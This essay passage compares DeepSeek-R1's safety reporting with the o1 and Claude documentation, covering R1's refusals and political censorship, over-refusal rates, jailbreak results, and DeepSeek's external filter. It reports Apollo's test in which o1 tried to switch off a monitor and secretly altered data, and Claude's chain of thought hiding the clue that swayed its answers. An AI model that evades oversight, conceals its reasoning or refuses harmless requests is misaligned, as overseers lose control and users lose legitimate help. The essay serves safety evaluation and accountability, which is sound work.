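DeepSeek dropped its explanation from the revised version. Appendix D.2 reuses much of the original discussion of results and still lists the 63.7% score, but omits the sentences on refusals and the "over 70%" figure.

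### What R1 was refusing

DeepSeek gives no example of a refused question. "Safety RL" could have made R1 refuse harmful requests, innocent questions that look harmful, or politically sensitive questions.

In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions in Chinese, 7.8 points more than V3. This difference can hardly explain R1's lower score on Chinese SimpleQA, because a test of short, settled facts should contain few harmful requests, if any.

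Refusing innocent questions is more likely, although R1 does not do it often in English. Zhou and colleagues gave the models 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones. R1 fully or partly refused 4% of them and V3 refused 2%, a difference of five prompts. In one of its refusals, R1 was asked why purple carrots should not get visas to enter the United States, and it replied that the People's Republic of China consistently advocates the principle of equality.

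Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) study stock political answers like this in *R1dacted*. They took sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, then collected questions on those topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any prompt that at least one of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe and, of the rest, kept only those that R1 censored, which left 10,030 English prompts. R1 answered 97.3% of them with a template favourable to China and 2.7% with an explicit refusal, in both cases without writing any reasoning first.

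The researchers selected the prompts for being censored, so these figures do not show how often R1 censors political questions in general. In a second, more informative experiment, they wrote 30 new questions for each of 96 sensitive categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories, and the lowest rate was 66.7%, for the Great Leap Forward. When the researchers translated the original prompts into Chinese, the language of the benchmark, R1 censored 99.57% of them.

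R1 censors answers even when people run it on their own machines, so the censorship is in the weights and does not depend on DeepSeek's external filter. Results from other models suggest that R1 acquired much of it after DeepSeek fine-tuned it on 800,000 samples. DeepSeek fine-tuned the distilled models on the same samples, yet none of them censored more than 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts. V3 censored only 13.4%.

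Naseh and colleagues also showed that fine-tuning can easily pass on censorship. When they added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples, the fine-tuned model censored its answers to 95.5% of new questions about Taiwan. If DeepSeek's 800,000 samples had contained many such answers, the distilled models would probably have become censored too. R1's censorship therefore most likely came from its last RL stage, which included safety RL, although the researchers did not test this directly.

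DeepSeek may well have treated political sensitivity as a safety issue. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* prints the full instructions for the company's external filter, which require answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". The unpublished guidelines for the safety reward model may have included a similar rule.

Political censorship would also explain why the Chinese score fell while the English one rose, since the Chinese test has far more questions about China. But *R1dacted* does not show which Chinese SimpleQA questions R1 refused, and 270 refusals would be a lot for a general-knowledge test that covers subjects such as engineering and natural science. Either R1 also refuses many uncontroversial questions about China, or refusals account for less of the gap than DeepSeek claimed. Anyone with enough computing power could check by running R1 on the test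 and seeing which questions it refuses. Only DeepSeek can verify the "over 70%" figure, because it did not release a version of R1 without safety RL.

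## Comparison with the safety documents for o1 and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic had already published safety documents for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek's results table compares R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek could have read both safety documents before writing its own report.

The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) covers the model's risks, safety tests and safeguards in more than forty pages. It is dated 5 December, so it doesn't cover exactly the version in DeepSeek's table. OpenAI also warns that results for the released model may differ slightly. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum* has 14 pages, about three of them on safety.

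| | R1 report, first version | o1 System Card | Claude 3.5 Sonnet addendum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-content tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreak tests | No | Yes | Red-teaming, no scores |
| Over-refusal tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous capabilities (biological, cyber, autonomy) | No | Yes, with scores | Yes, in words only |
| Outside testers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward hacking or deception | Reward hacking discussed, not tested | Yes | No |
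| Release decision tied to a risk level | No | Yes | Yes |

### What OpenAI reported about o1

On a set of deliberately difficult harmful requests, o1 avoided unsafe output 92% of the time, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o. It also answered 94% of the questions in XSTest, which are harmless but sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. On StrongReject, a jailbreak test that scores a model against the most effective 10% of attacks on each prompt, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 0.72, better than GPT-4o (0.22) but worse than the earlier o1-preview (0.84).

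OpenAI tested dangerous capabilities in more depth. In one study, 46 biology experts compared models' answers about creating biological threats with answers written by other experts. They judged o1's answers more accurate in 75% of comparisons. OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but that it would not enable non-experts to create one, because that takes laboratory skill. It rated o1 "medium" risk overall, the highest rating its rules allowed for release once safeguards were in place.

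The version of o1 in that 75% result had no safety training. OpenAI used such versions in several tests to see what the model could do when it did not refuse. DeepSeek had a stronger reason than OpenAI to run this kind of test, because R1 is an open-weight model and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

OpenAI also published unflattering findings from Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI systems. Apollo told o1 to pursue a goal at all costs and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. In these scenarios, o1 tried to switch off what it took to be a monitoring system 5% of the time and secretly altered data to serve its own goal 19% of the time. Apollo designed the scenarios to draw out such behaviour, so the figures do not measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

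### What Anthropic reported about Claude

Anthropic tested refusals on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 89.2% of the toxic prompts, down from 96.4% for its predecessor, and wrongly refused 5.3% of the harmless ones, down from 11.0%. Readers can see the tradeoff between the two kinds of error from these figures. DeepSeek gave no such figures for "safety RL", only a lower score on a factual test.

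Anthropic published its conclusions about dangerous capabilities without scores. It said that the model had improved in every domain it tested but did not need the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3, the next level in its release policy. Readers have to take this largely on trust, so the addendum is closer to the R1 report than a yes-or-no comparison suggests. It is still much stronger than the R1 report, because the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested the model before release and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed it independently.

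Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* appeared in February 2025, after R1, so DeepSeek could not have followed it as a standard. It is a useful comparison because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, like R1, shows users its reasoning. Anthropic checked that reasoning for harmful content separately from the final answer and found fewer violations in the reasoning than in the answer. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite for R1. Anthropic also ran a classifier that hides harmful reasoning from the user as the model writes it, which DeepSeek cannot do for copies running on other people's machines.

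Anthropic then tested whether the reasoning accurately described how the model reached its answer. It gave the model multiple-choice questions with and without a clue pointing to one option, and kept the cases in which the model switched to that option when the clue was added. The clue had almost certainly influenced those answers, so a faithful chain of thought would mention it. The model's chain of thought mentioned the clue only 30% of the time on one set of questions and 19% on another.

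The card also describes a different way of rewarding harmlessness. For prompts of varying harmfulness, Anthropic preferred the least harmful response if any response broke its policies, and the more helpful one if none did. DeepSeek's safety reward model gave no credit for helpfulness. On one set of Anthropic's internal test prompts, unnecessary refusals fell from 22.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.5% for the newer model, while policy violations rose from 0.2% to 0.6%. These results suggest that a developer can reduce refusals substantially with a small loss of safety, though they don't come from a controlled comparison of reward schemes.

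### Replies to the criticism

A technical report is a different kind of document from a system card, and nobody expects a paper on a training method to contain a biological risk assessment. This is a fair defence of the paper but a weaker defence of the release, because DeepSeek could have published a system card alongside the report and did not.

DeepSeek also disclosed far more about training than its rivals did. OpenAI's account of how it trained o1 takes up about a page and describes "large-scale reinforcement learning" on public, licensed and in-house data. It does not give the model's size, the RL algorithm or the rewards. DeepSeek gave all of these, along with methods that had failed. These details help researchers a great deal, and some of the analysis in earlier sections would be impossible for o1. But they are not enough to tell how R1 responds to harmful requests, which someone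 deciding whether to offer it to customers needs to know.

The best defence of the R1 report is that open weights let outsiders run the tests it omits, as well as better ones. Apollo had no access to o1's chain of thought and had to prompt the model for short summaries of it. METR tested an early version of o1 without knowing which tool formats OpenAI had trained it on, and thought its results might understate the model's abilities. Researchers studying R1 can read all of its reasoning and fine-tune the model themselves.

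Researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1 on 31 January 2025, eleven days after its release. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests in seven categories, and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each. According to Fortune (2025), the attack succeeded every time against R1 and 26% of the time against o1-preview.

The attack succeeded on all 50 prompts, a result too consistent to attribute to chance even with so small a sample. If the attack worked on less than 94% of HarmBench, 50 successes out of 50 would happen less than 5% of the time. The test did not measure how useful the harmful answers were, or how well R1 would resist people who attack it without an algorithm.

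CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, later compared R1 and two newer DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It warned that weak security could put developers and consumers at risk. NIST published the comparison with a statement about keeping the United States ahead in AI, so it is not a neutral party, though that doesn't make the measurements wrong.

All of these tests came after a release that DeepSeek could not take back, so it could fix the weakness only in its own service. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the same problem with the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An older, publicly known jailbreak worked unchanged on that model, and nobody can patch the copies already in circulation.

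Although outside testing is a good reason to publish weights, it doesn't justify skipping tests before release. DeepSeek could have run an experiment as small as Cisco's cheaply. The result might not have stopped the release, but DeepSeek could have warned users that R1 needed a filter.

### What peer review changed

That warning came nearly eight months later, in the safety section that DeepSeek added during peer review at *Nature* and kept in the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*. At least some of the testing happened after R1's release, since DeepSeek compared it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and took benchmark scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025.

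DeepSeek reports most results both with and without its "risk control system", the external filter on its own service. The filter first checks only the user's message against a list of keywords. If one matches, it sends the exchange to DeepSeek-V3 with eleven safety standards, and the service can retract the answer if V3 finds a violation. A harmful answer therefore never reaches V3 if the user's message matches no keyword.

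For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 in all. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks, combining the questions with instructions drawn at random from a collection of 2,232. The table gives percentages of all responses.

| Model | Unsafe | Refused | Unsafe when jailbroken | Refused when jailbroken |
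|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |
| V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |

With the filter, R1 looks as safe as o1 and safer than Claude. People who download R1 get the unfiltered version, which gave the most unsafe answers in both tests. Jailbreaks also succeeded against it more than twice as often as against any other model.

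The figures for other companies' models include whatever filters those companies use, so R1 without its filter is at a disadvantage against o1 or Claude. The comparison with V3 avoids this problem because neither model has a filter in the rows that list them alone. Jailbreaks raised V3's unsafe rate by 18.8 percentage points and R1's by 60.7. DeepSeek built both models on the same base, so something in R1's later training left it much easier to jailbreak.

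DeepSeek does not explain this, but says that R1 and o1, the two reasoning models in the test, rely more on external filters than the others do. That is true of R1, but for o1 it is a guess based on the high refusal rate. The *o1 System Card* says that o1 resists jailbreaks better because it can reason about safety policies before it answers. If that is right, learning to reason need not make a model easier to jailbreak, and R1's safety training is at fault.

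The filter also has a drawback. Under jailbreaks, R1 with the filter refused 87.3% of the time and gave a safe, informative answer only 8.4% of the time, compared with 51.9% for Claude. DeepSeek counts such answers as better than refusals because they can warn the user about the risk, though for questions this harmful, a refusal is still much better than an unsafe answer.

### Where DeepSeek's summary departs from its data

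DeepSeek's written conclusions are more favourable to R1 than its results support. It writes that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. This is accurate for DeepSeek's own service, where a filter reduces the rate of unsafe answers to those questions to 6.6%, compared with 12.3% for o1 and 14.1% for Claude. It is wrong for the model DeepSeek released, because without the filter R1 gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of the questions, the highest rate of any model in that category. R1's own worst category was harmful behaviour, at 32.5%.

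The ethics statement in the revised version has a similar problem. DeepSeek describes R1's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. The comparison is reasonable for direct questions and for a test in 50 languages, where R1 without the filter scored 74.2% and GPT-4o scored 75.2%. Under jailbreaks, though, R1's unsafe rate was 85.9% and GPT-4o's was 30.4%. OpenAI's filters may account for some of that gap, but probably not most of it, because V3's rate was only 36.4% with no filter.

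DeepSeek illustrates the danger of jailbreaks with Claude, whose share of safe responses fell by 33.8 percentage points. DeepSeek does not mention in the text that R1's share fell by 57 points without the filter, from 69.2% to 12.2%.

DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing the numbers that make these criticisms possible. It had no obligation to publish an 85.9% failure rate for a model that millions of people had downloaded. It also advises developers who build services on R1 to add a filter like its own.

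The larger weakness is in what DeepSeek tested. The revised version adds tests of harmful content, jailbreaks and over-refusal, which fills the first three gaps in the comparison with o1. These tests measure whether R1 produces content it should not, but not how much real help it could give someone making a weapon or attacking a network, although DeepSeek acknowledges that better reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable. DeepSeek also didn't test how easily fine-tuning removes R1's refusals, another risk it acknowledges. It reports no tests for deception, no outside testers before the release and no risk level above which it would have withheld the weights.

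### DeepSeek's disclosure after R1

Peer review improved what DeepSeek disclosed about R1's safety, but its disclosures about training data remained incomplete. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gave the company four points on its first fifteen indicators, which concern training data and are worth one point each. Two points were for explaining where R1's synthetic data came from and what it was for. The other two were for describing in general terms how DeepSeek cleans its data, which includes filtering out hate speech, pornography and violence. The company earned no points on how it carries out that filtering or on its sources of public, licensed and human-written data.
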